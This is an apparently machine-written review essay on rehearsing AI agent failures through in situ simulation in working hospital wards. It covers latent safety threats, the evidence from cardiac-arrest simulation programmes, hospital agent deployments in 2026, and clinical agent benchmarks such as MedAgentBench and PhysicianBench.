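# Rehearsing AI agent failures in live clinical workflows before deployment

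## In situ simulation and the AI agents now entering hospitals

In situ simulation means running a simulated medical case in a working clinical area, with the staff, equipment and computer systems that normally serve it. A team might try to resuscitate a manikin in a real emergency bay, using the department's own defibrillator, while patients wait a few metres away. Many early programmes used the method mainly for training. Brazil (2017) recounts in *Translational simulation* that the sessions had the unplanned benefit of exposing problems in the wards themselves, commonly with equipment, communication or local procedures.

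AI agents are now arriving on the same wards. An agent is software that uses an AI model to plan steps and act through tools, for example by writing to the health record or messaging a patient. It is an open question whether in situ simulation can vet such software before a hospital relies on it. No published study appears to have rehearsed an autonomous agent's failures in a working ward, so the case for doing so has to rest on findings from simulations on wards without agents and on experiments in which clinicians received AI advice in simulation suites.

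Suppose a hospital is about to switch on an agent that prepares discharge orders, and the vendor reports that it got 97% of orders correct on a set of stored cases. The hospital still needs to know what will happen to the other 3%, including who will see a wrong order first, on which screen, and what else that person will be doing at the time. It also needs to know whether the pharmacist will read the order as a colleague's considered decision or as a machine's suggestion, and whether anyone on the night shift knows how to turn the agent off. The answers depend on the ward, so a test on stored cases can't provide them. Published research does not fill the gap either. Ardic (2026) reviewed the literature on clinical AI agents and found mostly technical validation, prototypes and conceptual work, and rather little that followed agents prospectively through routine care.

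### Active errors and latent safety threats

Patient-safety specialists distinguish active errors, the mistakes people make at the bedside, from latent errors, the conditions that made those mistakes likely or let them do damage. The psychologist James Reason coined both terms. AHRQ PSNet's *Active Error (or Active Failure)*, a glossary entry on the US government's patient-safety website, defines an active error as one that occurs where a person meets some part of a larger system and that people usually notice quickly. Pressing the wrong button and ignoring a warning light are examples. The companion entry, *Latent Error (or Latent Condition)*, uses the example of an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. A nurse who programs the pump wrongly makes an active error. The latent error may be that the hospital owns several different models of pump, which makes such mistakes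 more likely.

In situ simulation is used to find latent safety threats, which are hidden conditions in equipment, space, staffing, software or procedure that can harm a patient when other things also go wrong. A second pump model on a ward is one example, and retraining one nurse would leave both models there for the next. Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues (2025) note in *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* that such a threat can lie dormant for a long time, because it takes a combination of factors to get past the system's existing defences.

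An agent's mistake doesn't quite fit the distinction between active errors and latent safety threats, because the standard definition of an active error has a human at the point of contact. The distinction is still useful in practice. If an agent prepares an order with the wrong dose, the order is the active error. If the agent sends its requests for help to a shared inbox that nobody watches at weekends, the inbox is a latent safety threat, and would remain one even if the vendor replaced the agent with a better model.

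### What happens in an ordinary session

*Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme at a New York City hospital from start to finish. The simulation team wrote each scenario with the department concerned and piloted it. Before the programme began, the organisers and the heads of each area agreed on "no-go" criteria for cancelling, postponing or moving a session when real patients needed the space or the staff.

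The sessions were unannounced, so the organisers briefed staff in two parts. Every month they emailed staff that simulated cardiac arrests would take place somewhere in the hospital and that taking part was voluntary. They also set out the ground rules, and repeated them before the debrief. Participants were to keep what happened confidential and accept a "fiction contract", an agreement to treat the simulated case as real. The organisers were assessing the system and the team, not individuals.

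Then a call went out, and the cardiac arrest team responded, presuming the emergency was real. They found a manikin with a monitor displaying its vital signs. Everything else was real, so staff had to fetch the crash cart and defibrillator from wherever the ward kept them. A session can therefore reveal that nobody knows where this equipment is. Most cases ran for 5 to 15 minutes.

One or two trained facilitators led a debrief of 10 to 30 minutes immediately after the simulation. They asked participants what their reactions were, what had gone well or badly, and which problems lay in the system. Another member of the simulation team only recorded findings, during both the case and the debrief. Reviewers later combined those notes with video of the session and filed each threat under equipment, medication, technical skill, or resources and systems. A physician from the simulation team and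 one from the relevant department rated how often each threat was likely to arise and how badly it could hurt someone, each on a scale of 1 to 4. The log then went to people who could act on it, such as nurse managers and central supply for equipment faults and those in charge of training for gaps in skill. The organisers told participants what had been fixed.

Other hospitals run these simulations differently. Weller and colleagues describe NetworkZ, New Zealand's national programme, which runs half-day courses with three simulations each. Staff play their usual roles and use the drugs and equipment available locally, and a local clinician acts as convenor, documents the threats and starts the follow-up. *Interprofessional In Situ Simulation's Impact on Healthcare Personnel's Competence* describes a Norwegian hospital that put a "Training" sign in the ward and dressed its facilitators in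 yellow vests. Some simulations need more than a manikin. *Interprofessional Collaboration in Building In Situ Simulations to Identify Threats* describes how, before a neonatal unit moved to a new building, its simulation team scripted parts for parents, who tested everyday processes such as phoning in for an update on their baby. For an agent that messages patients, having someone play the patient or relative would matter more than having a realistic manikin.

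In the New Zealand courses, scenarios unfold as they would in life, and the organisers do not try to provoke errors or mislead anyone. This approach would have to change for agents. A rehearsal, meaning an in situ simulation in which an AI agent takes part, may include an injected failure, which is an agent error that the organisers cause or script on purpose. Staff would then be working with information that their colleagues had deliberately made wrong. Clinicians came to trust simulation through a practice that avoided this, and experience with ordinary sessions does not establish how staff would react to it.

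Such a rehearsal would be a form of what Brazil named translational simulation, which aims directly to improve care and the systems that deliver it, by diagnosing problems or by testing and embedding changes. The term refers to a simulation's purpose, while "in situ" refers to its location. Brazil and Reedy (2024), in *Translational simulation revisited*, explain the need for it with an example from drug safety: teaching nurses that rapid intravenous potassium is dangerous may achieve little until the hospital removes the concentrated ampoules from its wards. They also warn against treating training and system improvement as rivals, since people learn in both. But *Reimagining simulation for quality and safety in healthcare* argues that a systems-focused debrief should collect data on how the system performed, whereas a training debrief would mainly help participants reflect on themselves.

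### What makes a piece of software an agent

Hospitals have used predictive software for years. A typical sepsis alert calculates a patient's risk from vital signs and laboratory results and shows a warning, but a clinician takes any action that follows.

Ardic lists three features that distinguish agents from conventional decision support: they plan towards a goal, use tools, and adapt their actions to intermediate results. An agent preparing a patient for discharge might read the chart, find that a prescription is missing, prepare it, query the pharmacy's stock, and switch to another product if the first is unavailable. Because each step builds on the last, an early mistake, such as using an out-of-date allergy list, can affect every later step while the result still looks coherent. Ardic also points out that human oversight is a safeguard for deployment, not part of the agent's own capability.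 The hospital therefore has to provide that oversight and find out whether it works.

How much a mistake can do depends on the agent's permissions, above all on whether it has write access, which is permission to change records, place orders or send messages as opposed to reading only. Products sold as agents fall into three groups:

- Agents that summarise read the record and produce a digest for a member of staff. Nothing changes for the patient until that person does something.
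- Agents that draft for approval prepare a note, an order or a message and leave it pending until someone signs it.
- Agents that act place the order, book the appointment or send the message themselves.

The boundaries between these types of agent are less clear than they look. When a busy clinician approves every draft unread, a drafting agent effectively becomes an acting one, even though no one has changed a setting. A summary can also harm a patient if it omits a result that would have made the reader reconsider.

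### What hospitals are running in 2026

Epic, the most consequential supplier, holds 43.7% of the acute-care market for electronic health records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Its Agent Factory platform lets health systems build, run and monitor their own agents without writing code. Early adopters were using it in August 2026, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. When Epic previewed the platform in March, Fierce Healthcare's *HIMSS26* (2026) reported that hospitals would be able to equip agents with their own policies and knowledge bases. A vendor's test score is even weaker evidence about an agent built this way, because no vendor has tested the version the hospital assembled.

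Most of the public detail comes from two American health systems. Epic's *Advocate Health, ECU Health See Early Wins with Agent Factory* (2026) describes Advocate as live with "autonomous agents" for inpatient pharmacy and infusion chart preparation, though their tasks are more modest than "autonomous" suggests. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) reports that the pharmacy agent reviews a patient's history, medications and progress notes and writes a short summary. The summary helps a pharmacist verify medication orders, which is a safety check. Other Advocate agents automate parts of infusion scheduling and of communication with patients through MyChart, Epic's patient portal. HLTH does not report whether staff approve each message before it goes out, so it is unclear whether these agents only draft messages or also send them.

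ECU Health, a regional system in North Carolina, has one agent that summarises charts for the nurses who handle transfers between hospitals and another that prepares case managers for discharge rounds. ECU and Epic themselves reported a saving of about 20 hours of chart review a week. HLTH and Fierce Healthcare attribute the saving to the transfer agent, while Epic attributes it to the discharge summaries. ECU also reported no hallucinations (invented content) from the transfer agent since its launch, but HLTH doesn't say how anyone checked, so there may have been some that nobody noticed.

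As soon as ECU's discharge agent went live, staff complained that its summaries were too long, and ECU adjusted the prompts. The report mentions no problems with the content, but the length didn't suit staff reading the summaries during a working day. A rehearsal might have caught this before launch.

AI drafting of clinical notes is already common. Epic's charting tool listens to the conversation between clinician and patient, drafts the note and queues other documentation for review, and a version for bedside nurses was live at 11 health systems by August. Agents that carry out tasks are furthest along in administration. *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* (Pennic, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division now offers agents for managing appointments, prescription refills and portal password resets. Of these tasks, refills begin to overlap with clinical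 care.

The agents are also gaining access to more software. *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps* (Landi, 2026) reported in October that Epic's agents can now fetch information and perform tasks in other companies' applications. *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027* (Deans, 2026) quotes an Epic executive who said the company will let outside agents connect to its software in 2027, though she did not specify which clinical functions they could use. A hospital could soon have one company's agent working inside another company's record system without either vendor having tested the two together on that hospital's wards.

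Nobody has a good count of how many hospitals run agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI strategy officials for the digital security company Imprivata. Of these, 28% said their organisations had agents in production, and another 44% were piloting or testing them. The survey also found that 72% said AI tools or agents were going into use without formal approval from the IT department, but the question didn't separate the two, so the number of unapproved agents is unclear. Imprivata has a stake in the results, because in March it launched a product for controlling AI agents' access to clinical systems (Imprivata, 2026). *Four Digital Transformation Lessons for Healthcare Agentic AI* (McHugh and Higley, 2026), written by two consultants, puts the share of health systems that have deployed agentic AI at only 3%. Different definitions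 of an agent could explain much of the gap.

Wolters Kluwer (2026), another vendor, found that 40% of the health workers and administrators it surveyed had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work, and nearly 20% had used one. Anyone planning rehearsals may therefore need to start by listing the AI tools in use, since a hospital cannot rehearse the failure of an agent it does not know about.

### How an agent's error reaches a patient

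Reason's best-known image for accidents is a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a barrier between a hazard and a patient, with holes that open and close, and harm follows when the holes happen to line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* notes that this image shifts attention from the individual to the system.

Bettelheim also recounts a 2024 incident in Ontario in which several lapses combined to cause a breach involving a piece of software. A meeting agent from the transcription company Otter joined a hospital physicians' meeting through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed a discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom had left the hospital. Such products are designed to transcribe meetings and circulate the notes. The breach also happened because nobody had updated the invitation list and nobody removed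 the agent from the meeting. Testing the agent's transcription accuracy would not have revealed either lapse.

Clinical work has many more such handoffs. Seth Hain, who leads research and development at Epic, estimates in Anthropic's *Q&A with Seth Hain, SVP of R&D at Epic* that a patient's record passes through more than a hundred handoffs between people from the emergency department to follow-up at home. That is an executive's rough figure, but even a tenth as many handoffs would leave many points where an error could get through or someone could catch it.

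An AI agent might leave a blood thinner off a patient's discharge medication list. The pharmacist may notice, or may assume that the doctor stopped the drug on purpose. The nurse reviewing the list with the patient may notice if the screen shows the old list beside the new one. The patient's daughter may ask about the missing pill, and whoever answers may trust the printout over her. The omission harms the patient only if none of them catches it. In a rehearsal, the hospital can give the same people the same wrong list for a fictional patient and see who catches the error.

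## What in situ simulation has uncovered and how strong the evidence is

Hospitals that run in situ simulations nearly always find faults, and many are indisputable, such as an emergency kit with the wrong needles, an alarm button that rings in the wrong place, or a lift that goes down when someone has sent it up. It is much harder to show that the sessions find more than a cheaper check would, or that patients do better afterwards. Most of the evidence also comes from simulated emergencies, whereas the AI agents now reaching hospitals mostly do routine work on records, medication and discharge.

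### Faults found on working wards

The New York cardiac arrest programme ran 74 unannounced simulations over 24 months. Almost two-thirds took place in labour and delivery or the adult emergency department, while the endoscopy suite, the cardiac catheterisation laboratory and the hospital lobby had one each. Bentley and colleagues reduced hundreds of observations to 106 distinct threats, of which they classified 41 as resources and systems, 36 as technical skill, 21 as equipment and 8 as medication.

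In one session, a resident doctor asked for the kit used to drill a needle into bone to give drugs when nobody can get into a vein. A nurse fetched it quickly, but it held only child-sized needles and the simulated patient was an adult. The simulation team had the stocking staff correct the kit, and later that day it was used in a real cardiac arrest on the same unit. The hospital then began auditing all of these kits. The timing was luck and can't be used to estimate lives saved, but it shows that the fault could have mattered. Elsewhere, a bedside button labelled "Code Blue", the usual call for a cardiac arrest, rang the nursing station instead of summoning the arrest team. An airway cart lacked breathing tubes even though they appeared on its signed stocking list.

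Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues staged 36 unannounced simulated cardiac arrests in four Danish hospitals between July 2018 and December 2020 (*In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, 2023). They recorded 30 system errors, or 0.8 per session. Half of the errors delayed treatment, and others forced staff to improvise or skip a step.

Sixteen of the 30 errors were in software. Emergency calls failed to override ordinary phone calls, or never reached some telephones. The local alarm failed four times, so staff had to find another way to get help. The system that gives emergency teams priority in the lifts failed three times. In one session, a specialist accepted the call on the telephone system, but the switchboard's system never registered it.

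These software faults most resemble those a hospital would look for around an AI agent. Some of them lay in the connections between telephones, pagers and a switchboard, where a test of any one product could easily have missed them. An agent that refers a doubtful order to a pharmacist depends on the same kind of connection. Stærk and colleagues had set out to document resuscitation, not to find system errors, and their debriefers pursued system problems only when participants brought them up.

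*Detecting latent safety threats in an interprofessional training that combines in situ* (Couto, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes a simulation programme in a freestanding emergency department in São Paulo, seven kilometres from its main hospital. The programme began after a 28-year-old man almost died while staff struggled with airway equipment and failed to communicate. Over a year, 49 scheduled ten-minute scenarios uncovered 56 safety threats, 23 of them involving equipment. A laryngoscope, the lighted blade for seeing into the throat, did not work in one session and had weak batteries in another. Staff also lost time looking for the bag of equipment for difficult airways, and made an error diluting a child's medicine. The department's changes included setting up fixed emergency teams of six to eight people, each with a role agreed beforehand.

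Much of the São Paulo list fits the definition of an active error better than that of a latent threat. One entry, for example, is a failure to check the pulse after the heart rhythm changed. A latent condition such as poor training or a crowded room may well have caused it, but the list records only the lapse. The New York list also mixes active errors with latent threats. Its most frequent entry, recorded 29 times, was that staff did not know how to use the defibrillator or used it wrongly.

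The largest collection of latent safety threats comes from Advocate Health, the system that now has pharmacy and infusion agents live. Congenie, Bartjen and Gutierrez (2023), in *Learning from latent safety threats identified during simulation to improve patient safety*, classified 1,318 threats from 232 simulations. AONL's *Use of latent safety threats explored*, a notice for nurse leaders, says the researchers collected them in a single year and developed their own taxonomy. It calls the sessions simulation-based training, so some may have taken place away from working wards. The researchers gave each site and the organisation as a whole standard dashboards of the results. With this much data, a hospital group can check whether an item missing on one ward is also missing on others.

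Some of the most striking problems were found in new units. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* describes a recently opened ward for pregnant women where nobody had activated the bedside emergency buttons. In the same programme, a simulated emergency in a birth centre revealed that staff did not carry the key they needed to get in. *Interprofessional Collaboration in Building In Situ Simulations to Identify Threats* reports that the neonatal unit that scripted parts for parents before its move found 89 threats in six four-hour sessions. For example, portable devices did not receive alarms, and the birthing room doors, when open, blocked the way into the room for stabilising infants. A newly installed AI agent is like a new building in that its connections are untested and staff have not yet formed habits around it.

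### How people detect, sort and count threats

Most programmes rely on discussion to identify safety threats. *Using in Situ Simulation to Identify Latent Safety Threats in Emergency Medicine* (Grace and O'Malley, 2024) reviewed 15 studies from working emergency departments. In about two-thirds of them, people documented threats during the debrief or discussion, and in a third during the simulation itself. A fifth used participant surveys and a fifth used video.

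A debrief reveals a problem only if participants noticed it and are willing to raise it. In São Paulo, the debrief also had to fit into ten minutes because the bay had to be ready for real patients. An observer can see a nurse walk past the cart she is looking for, but only if the observer is looking that way at the time. Video can be watched again, but reviewing it takes hours.

The highest count in Grace and O'Malley's review, 43 threats per case, came from combining several methods and using observers and participants from different professions. Expertise also seems to matter. Bentley and colleagues mention a trauma programme called TRUST, in which 12 simulations revealed more than 150 threats that experts scored as critical. *The use of healthcare simulation to identify and address latent safety threats* (Lounsbury, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the TRUST researchers attributed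 the high yield to video review and to human factors specialists, who study how people and work systems fit together.

Sorting the threats requires more judgement. Bentley and colleagues put each threat in the single category that suited it best, although many suited several. Reviewers settled disagreements by discussion, and nobody measured how often independent raters would have agreed. Washock, Nimmo and colleagues list four existing classification schemes that a hospital might adopt in *Latent Safety Threats* (2026), a position statement for the Society for Simulation in Healthcare. In a companion document, *Position Statement* (2026), they classify one example, two look-alike vials of saline found side by side, under more than one scheme. It is a problem of equipment and process on a basic spreadsheet, but of task and environment under SEIPS, a model of how the parts of a work system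 affect safety.

The society surveyed its members who run in situ simulations and found wide variation in how they collect, report and deal with threats. Its working group also searched the literature and found no published standards. *GENESISS 2* (Evans, Woodruff and colleagues, 2022) had noted the lack of a standard approach four years earlier. It is also unclear which threats are most common. Equipment threats were the most common in Grace and O'Malley's review, appearing in 83% of cases. *Latent safety threats and countermeasures in the operating theater* (Long, Webster and Holliday, 2022) found that gaps in knowledge and skills were common across 21 New Zealand hospitals. Threats may differ between operating theatres and emergency departments, or people may have recorded different things.

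Managers can't judge a programme by its threats per session because published rates vary too widely. At the low end, Knight, MacGloin and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program*, logged 44 threats in 201 courses at a London children's intensive care unit, about a seventieth of the rate in the neonatal unit.

| Study | Sessions | Threats | Threats per session | Something that affected the count |
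|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and colleagues | 201 | 44 | 0.2 | Faculty recorded threats on a form during the debrief |
| Stærk and colleagues | 36 | 30 | 0.8 | Researchers left out errors of clinical performance |
| Couto and colleagues | 49 | 56 | 1.1 | Facilitators used a checklist and included lapses of skill |
| Bentley and colleagues | 74 | 106 | 1.4 | Reviewers counted a recurring threat once |
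| Congenie and colleagues | 232 | 1,318 | 5.7 | Researchers collected threats systematically across a health system |
| *Interprofessional Collaboration in Building In Situ Simulations to Identify Threats* | 6 | 89 | 14.8 | Each session lasted four hours and tested a unit before it opened |

The way repeats are counted can by itself change the rate. In New York, seven of the most common problems accounted for 116 observations, so counting every occurrence would have roughly doubled the rate or more. Counting only distinct threats also lowers the rate for long programmes, because later sessions keep turning up problems that are already on the list. Stærk and colleagues note that their rate would have been higher if they had included errors in following the treatment algorithm, which they published separately.

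Many studies don't give enough detail to make such corrections. Lounsbury and colleagues reviewed 66 studies from 2014 to 2024 whose main purpose was to find threats through simulation. In a third of them, the researchers did not state how they had identified the threats, so readers can't tell whether they searched systematically or noticed the threats by chance.

Lounsbury and colleagues also checked how far each study drew on systems theory, which explains safety through the interactions between people, equipment, tasks and organisation. They found unclear or no use in 36.4% of studies, partial use in 43.9% and full use in 19.7%. This affects what a hospital does next, because investigators who overlook interactions are more likely to attribute a threat to one person's failure to follow the rules, and then to correct the person. If a nurse in a rehearsal approved an agent's wrong order,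 investigators might send her for retraining without fixing the screen that hid where the order came from.

In 80.3% of the studies, the researchers described acting on what they had found. Seventeen studies relied on one-off fixes, while nine had some way to assign the work, follow it up or check whether the threat came back. Describing an action doesn't prove that it worked. Weller and colleagues have separately studied how many threats hospitals resolve.

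### Whether live sessions find what other methods miss

A useful test of simulation is whether it finds safety problems missing from staff incident reports. Knight and colleagues compared the 44 threats found in seven years of simulations with 1,946 incidents that staff on the same unit had reported, starting a year before the simulation programme began. Thirty-four of the threats (77%) never appeared among the incidents, and only 24 incidents (1%) resembled a threat from the simulations.

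Knight and colleagues read the 77% as a sign of simulation's unique value, and they must be partly right. People seldom file incident reports about not knowing how to use a defibrillator. A simulation exposed that problem, and the unit started workshops. But a threat can also be absent from the reports because it never affected a real patient, or because nobody reported it when it did. The researchers acknowledge that voluntary reports capture only a minority of incidents. The two doctors who categorised both sets of problems were also fellows of the simulation programme, which could have biased their judgements.

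At least one threat found in simulation later occurred in real care. During a simulated massive haemorrhage involving the intensive care unit and the blood transfusion laboratory, staff collected the wrong unit of blood. Before the programme repeated the scenario, a real child received blood meant for another child. The real error is better evidence that the simulation had found a dangerous weakness than a severity score is. It also shows that patients remain at risk until someone fixes the weakness.

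The 1% matters as much as the 77%, particularly for AI agents. Of the 806 incidents that Knight and colleagues could categorize, 64% concerned medication, mostly errors in recording drugs or spillages of controlled ones. Only 3 of the 44 simulated threats did. The scenarios drew on real events but were built around crises such as cardiac arrest and catastrophic bleeding, where everyday slips in drug administration rarely arise. An agent that prepares orders or reconciles medication lists would make its mistakes in everyday tasks. A hospital could simulate an ordinary drug round, but we can't assume it would work as well as simulating emergencies has.

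The case against simulation centres is plausible but largely untested. Stærk and colleagues argue that a centre would have missed their errors, because many arose while staff were summoning help or travelling to the patient. This is persuasive for errors involving lifts and telephones, since a centre doesn't have the hospital's own. Randomised trials comparing in situ and off-site simulation have mostly measured learning. Sørensen, Van der Vleuten and colleagues (2013), in *'In situ simulation' versus 'off site simulation' in obstetric emergencies*, designed a Danish trial whose title lists its outcomes as knowledge, safety attitudes, team performance, stress and motivation. A hospital could use those outcomes to judge where its staff train better, but not which location exposes more faults.

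Comparisons of in situ simulation with desk analysis, in which a group works out on paper how a process could fail, appear to be even rarer, as do comparisons with a walk-through of the ward. The New York, Danish, São Paulo and London teams reported neither. Knight and colleagues list safety walk-rounds among the sources they could have used alongside their incident reports.

We can guess from the lists of faults what such a comparison would find. Anyone with a checklist could have discovered the laryngoscope's weak batteries or the expired box of emergency medicine in Denmark, without a manikin or a team. Finding the problems with the misdirected "Code Blue" button and the birth centre key required someone to try using them, which a careful walk-through might have included. Finding confusion over who leads a resuscitation requires a live team. Paper checks can also mislead. The New York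 airway cart had its signed stocking list, and in Denmark a set of anaesthetic equipment was sealed but incomplete. It would make sense to run the simple checks first and keep live sessions for faults that emerge only when people work together. Stærk and colleagues likewise recommend assessing the workspace beforehand.

Unannounced simulations may have less of an advantage over announced ones than their advocates think. Bentley and colleagues argue that unannounced sessions capture threats more completely because staff cannot prepare for them. Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, tried both kinds in a Quebec emergency department. One researcher focused on spotting threats in each session, and recorded 14 in 13 announced sessions and 5 in 5 unannounced ones. The rates are practically the same, but with only five unannounced sessions, the study could easily have missed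 a real difference.

### Whether patients do better

Research on patient outcomes has looked mainly at in situ simulation as training. *In situ simulation for cardiopulmonary resuscitation training* (Cortegiani, Ippolito and colleagues, 2025) is a review conducted for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation. It covers ten studies that compared in situ sessions with traditional training, four of them randomised. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low for every outcome. Only two studies reported survival, and neither was randomised.

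One of the two, by a different Knight, compared children who had cardiac arrests before and after an American hospital added monthly in situ sessions to its training. Survival to discharge rose from 50 of 124 patients (40.3%) to 28 of 46 (60.9%). However, the later group was small, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.02 to 4.25, which is compatible with almost no effect. The change in the children's neurological condition did not differ significantly between the periods. Other improvements at the hospital between the two periods could also explain some or all of the rise in survival.

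The randomised trials are better protected against that problem, but they measured how staff or students performed in simulations. In one, nurses who had short drills on their wards every two months took a median of 13 seconds from calling for help to starting chest compressions, compared with 33 seconds for nurses with standard training. In a Chinese trial, medical students who trained in a resuscitation room or intensive care unit averaged about 68 on a performance test, against 46 for those who trained in a classroom. This trial comes closest to isolating the effect of location, though students in a resuscitation room are not quite comparable to nurses on their own wards. An American trial found greater gains in skill from in situ training, but it also spread that training over six monthly sessions, so the spacing may explain some of the difference.

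*Educational and Patient Care Impacts of In Situ Simulation in Healthcare* (2024), a review of 62 articles that pooled 24 of them, found a more favourable result. Adding in situ simulation to existing training was associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 0.66, confidence interval 0.55 to 0.78). If 10 in 100 patients had died before, that would mean about 7 in 100 afterwards. The two reviews disagree less than they seem to, because the pooled mortality figure compares existing training with and without added in situ simulation, so it can't separate the benefit of the ward setting from the benefit of more practice. Compared with traditional simulation, in situ simulation improved technical skills but had mixed results for knowledge and learners' preferences.

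Obstetrics has some of the more encouraging findings. *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education for healthcare* reports that in situ rehearsals of emergency caesareans consistently shortened the time from decision to delivery and improved babies' condition one minute after birth. Across multidisciplinary obstetric simulations in general, the effects on injuries and on later scores of the babies' condition were favourable but not always statistically significant. The evidence from operating theatres is more limited. Sarwani, Sulaiman and O'Keeffe (2025), in *The Impact of Multidisciplinary In Situ Simulation-Based Team Training in the Operating*, found 12 studies. Three linked the training directly to survival or complications, and two of those were reviews.

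In all of this work, patients may have benefited because staff had practised, rather than because hospitals had found and removed latent threats. Whether removing threats reduces harm matters more for vetting an AI agent, and Knight and colleagues in London came closest to testing that. After the unit changed how staff collected blood and trained them in the new protocol, staff reported no incidents during its four catastrophic haemorrhages in 2013. In 2014 and 2015 they again reported trouble reaching the transfusion technician, because nobody had activated the emergency call properly. The researchers accept that such events are too rare to prove statistically that care became safer.

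### Missed threats, unpublished failures and harmless finds

Nobody knows what share of a ward's latent threats a session detects, because the total is unknown. At the London unit, the number of threats found peaked in 2012 and then fell every year. The unit may have become safer, or the scenarios may have already revealed all the threats they could. A session that finds no threats is equally hard to interpret.

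Organisers could estimate a miss rate by planting known faults and counting how many of them participants notice. A rehearsal with an AI agent would partly do this, since the organisers know how many wrong orders they injected and can count how many of those the staff stop. They would still not know how many latent threats exist around the agent, such as an alert that goes to a phone nobody carries.

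Publication bias may also make in situ simulation look more effective than it is. Gómez-Pérez, Escrivá Peiró and colleagues (2023), in *In Situ Simulation*, found no study in which the method failed to detect threats, and they took this as confirmation of its value. It could just as well mean that hospitals that found no threats had little to publish. The people who run a simulation programme often report on it themselves, and they have an interest in showing that it finds threats. Lounsbury and colleagues excluded studies in which threats came up incidentally, so their review can't show how often sessions with other aims find them.

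Some of these threats might never have hurt anyone. Knight and colleagues graded 18 of their 44 threats as having only the potential to cause harm and 20 as likely to cause minimal harm. They expected the remaining six to cause significant temporary harm, and none to cause permanent harm or death. Bentley and colleagues judged that four of their 106 threats needed fixing immediately. They also multiplied each threat's frequency and severity scores and classed the 15 threats that scored above 8, out of a possible 16, as high risk. The frequency score combined what reviewers had seen in the simulations with what doctors remembered from real cases. Doctors would have no such memories of a new AI agent, so a hospital would have to guess how often the agent makes a given mistake unless it had measured that beforehand.

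## What to test before a rehearsal, and what those tests cannot show

A rehearsal takes nurses, doctors and pharmacists away from patients, so a hospital shouldn't use one to discover that its agent miscalculates doses or opens the wrong chart. Tests that take less staff time can find those faults. These tests, roughly from least to most like work on the ward, are tasks in a simulated health record, conversations with simulated patients, runs in a simulated hospital, and silent trials, which run an AI system on live clinical data while hiding its output from staff.

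These tests can also estimate how often the agent makes each kind of mistake, which rehearsals are too small to do. If an agent gets one order in 1,000 wrong and staff see 100 of its orders over a series of sessions, there is about a 10% chance that any of those orders contains a genuine error.

### Tasks in a simulated health record

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on a record server that holds about 785,000 entries from the de-identified histories of 100 Stanford patients. Two physicians wrote 300 tasks for an agent to carry out on it. The server follows FHIR, a data-exchange standard that most commercial record systems support, so the agent sends it much the same requests as it would send a hospital's own system.

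Each task combines a clinician's instruction with local details such as drug codes. In one, the agent has to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is below a threshold, order 10 milliequivalents of potassium for every 0.1 of shortfall. With a threshold of 3.5 and a result of 3.2, the right order is 30 milliequivalents. The agent has at most eight rounds, and in each it can read from the record, submit an order or finish. Rule-based checks then compare its answer with a reference solution or inspect the contents of its order. The agent gets only one attempt at each task, because one wrong action in a clinic can do harm. The score is the share of tasks completed, which mainly reflects whether the agent can find the right data and turn an instruction into a correctly formed order.

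The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of the tasks. In July 2026, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) reported in *Cura 1T* scores of 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 91.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 89.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.0% for Cura 1T, their own company's healthcare model. They ran the tasks through different software, so these scores aren't strictly comparable with the original ones, but they clearly leave little room for improvement.

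A high score is also weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues studied where their model failed on the benchmark and generated training examples to correct those kinds of failure. They kept the benchmark's own tasks out of the training data, but the score is still less informative about work that nobody has trained the model for. Scores also depend on the software around the model. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that a revised version of the benchmark raised the score of GPT-4.1, a much older model, to 91%, and that adding a memory component raised it to 98%. A hospital therefore has to test its agent as configured, because it learns little from the score of the model inside.

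Longer tasks are much harder. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 tasks from real written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. A task takes 27 tool calls on average, and the agent's orders enter the simulated record, where scripts check them. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks on a single attempt but only 28% on all three attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had beaten GPT-5.5 on MedAgentBench, completed 6%. Newer versions of both models have since come out, and differences in the test software may explain some of the gap. Even so, a hospital that had chosen between them by their MedAgentBench scores would have picked the weaker model for this kind of work.

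Liu and colleagues also found that when GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 failed to carry out an action, it had most often written the right action in its note but never placed the order. Staff could easily miss this on a ward, because a doctor who reads that a scan is on order has no reason to check. PhysicianBench doesn't yet cover discharge summaries, medication management or other inpatient work.

*HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 75 tasks. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 57.3% of them, and GPT-6 Astra completed 50.7%. But the tasks involve analysing scans, pathology slides and databases, so a hospital can learn little from the results about how well the same models would place orders.

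Running each task only once also hides inconsistency. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran 50 MedAgentBench tasks five times each with identical inputs and compared the orders the agent placed. With the larger of the two small open models tested, at a setting that lets its output vary, 43 tasks led to an order in at least one run, and in all 43 the set of orders differed between runs. In 26 of these tasks, the agent placed an order on some runs and none on others. In 28, it changed a code, a recorded value or a dose. The benchmark marked 22 of the 43 as failures on all five runs, so the score did not show that the agent was failing in different ways.

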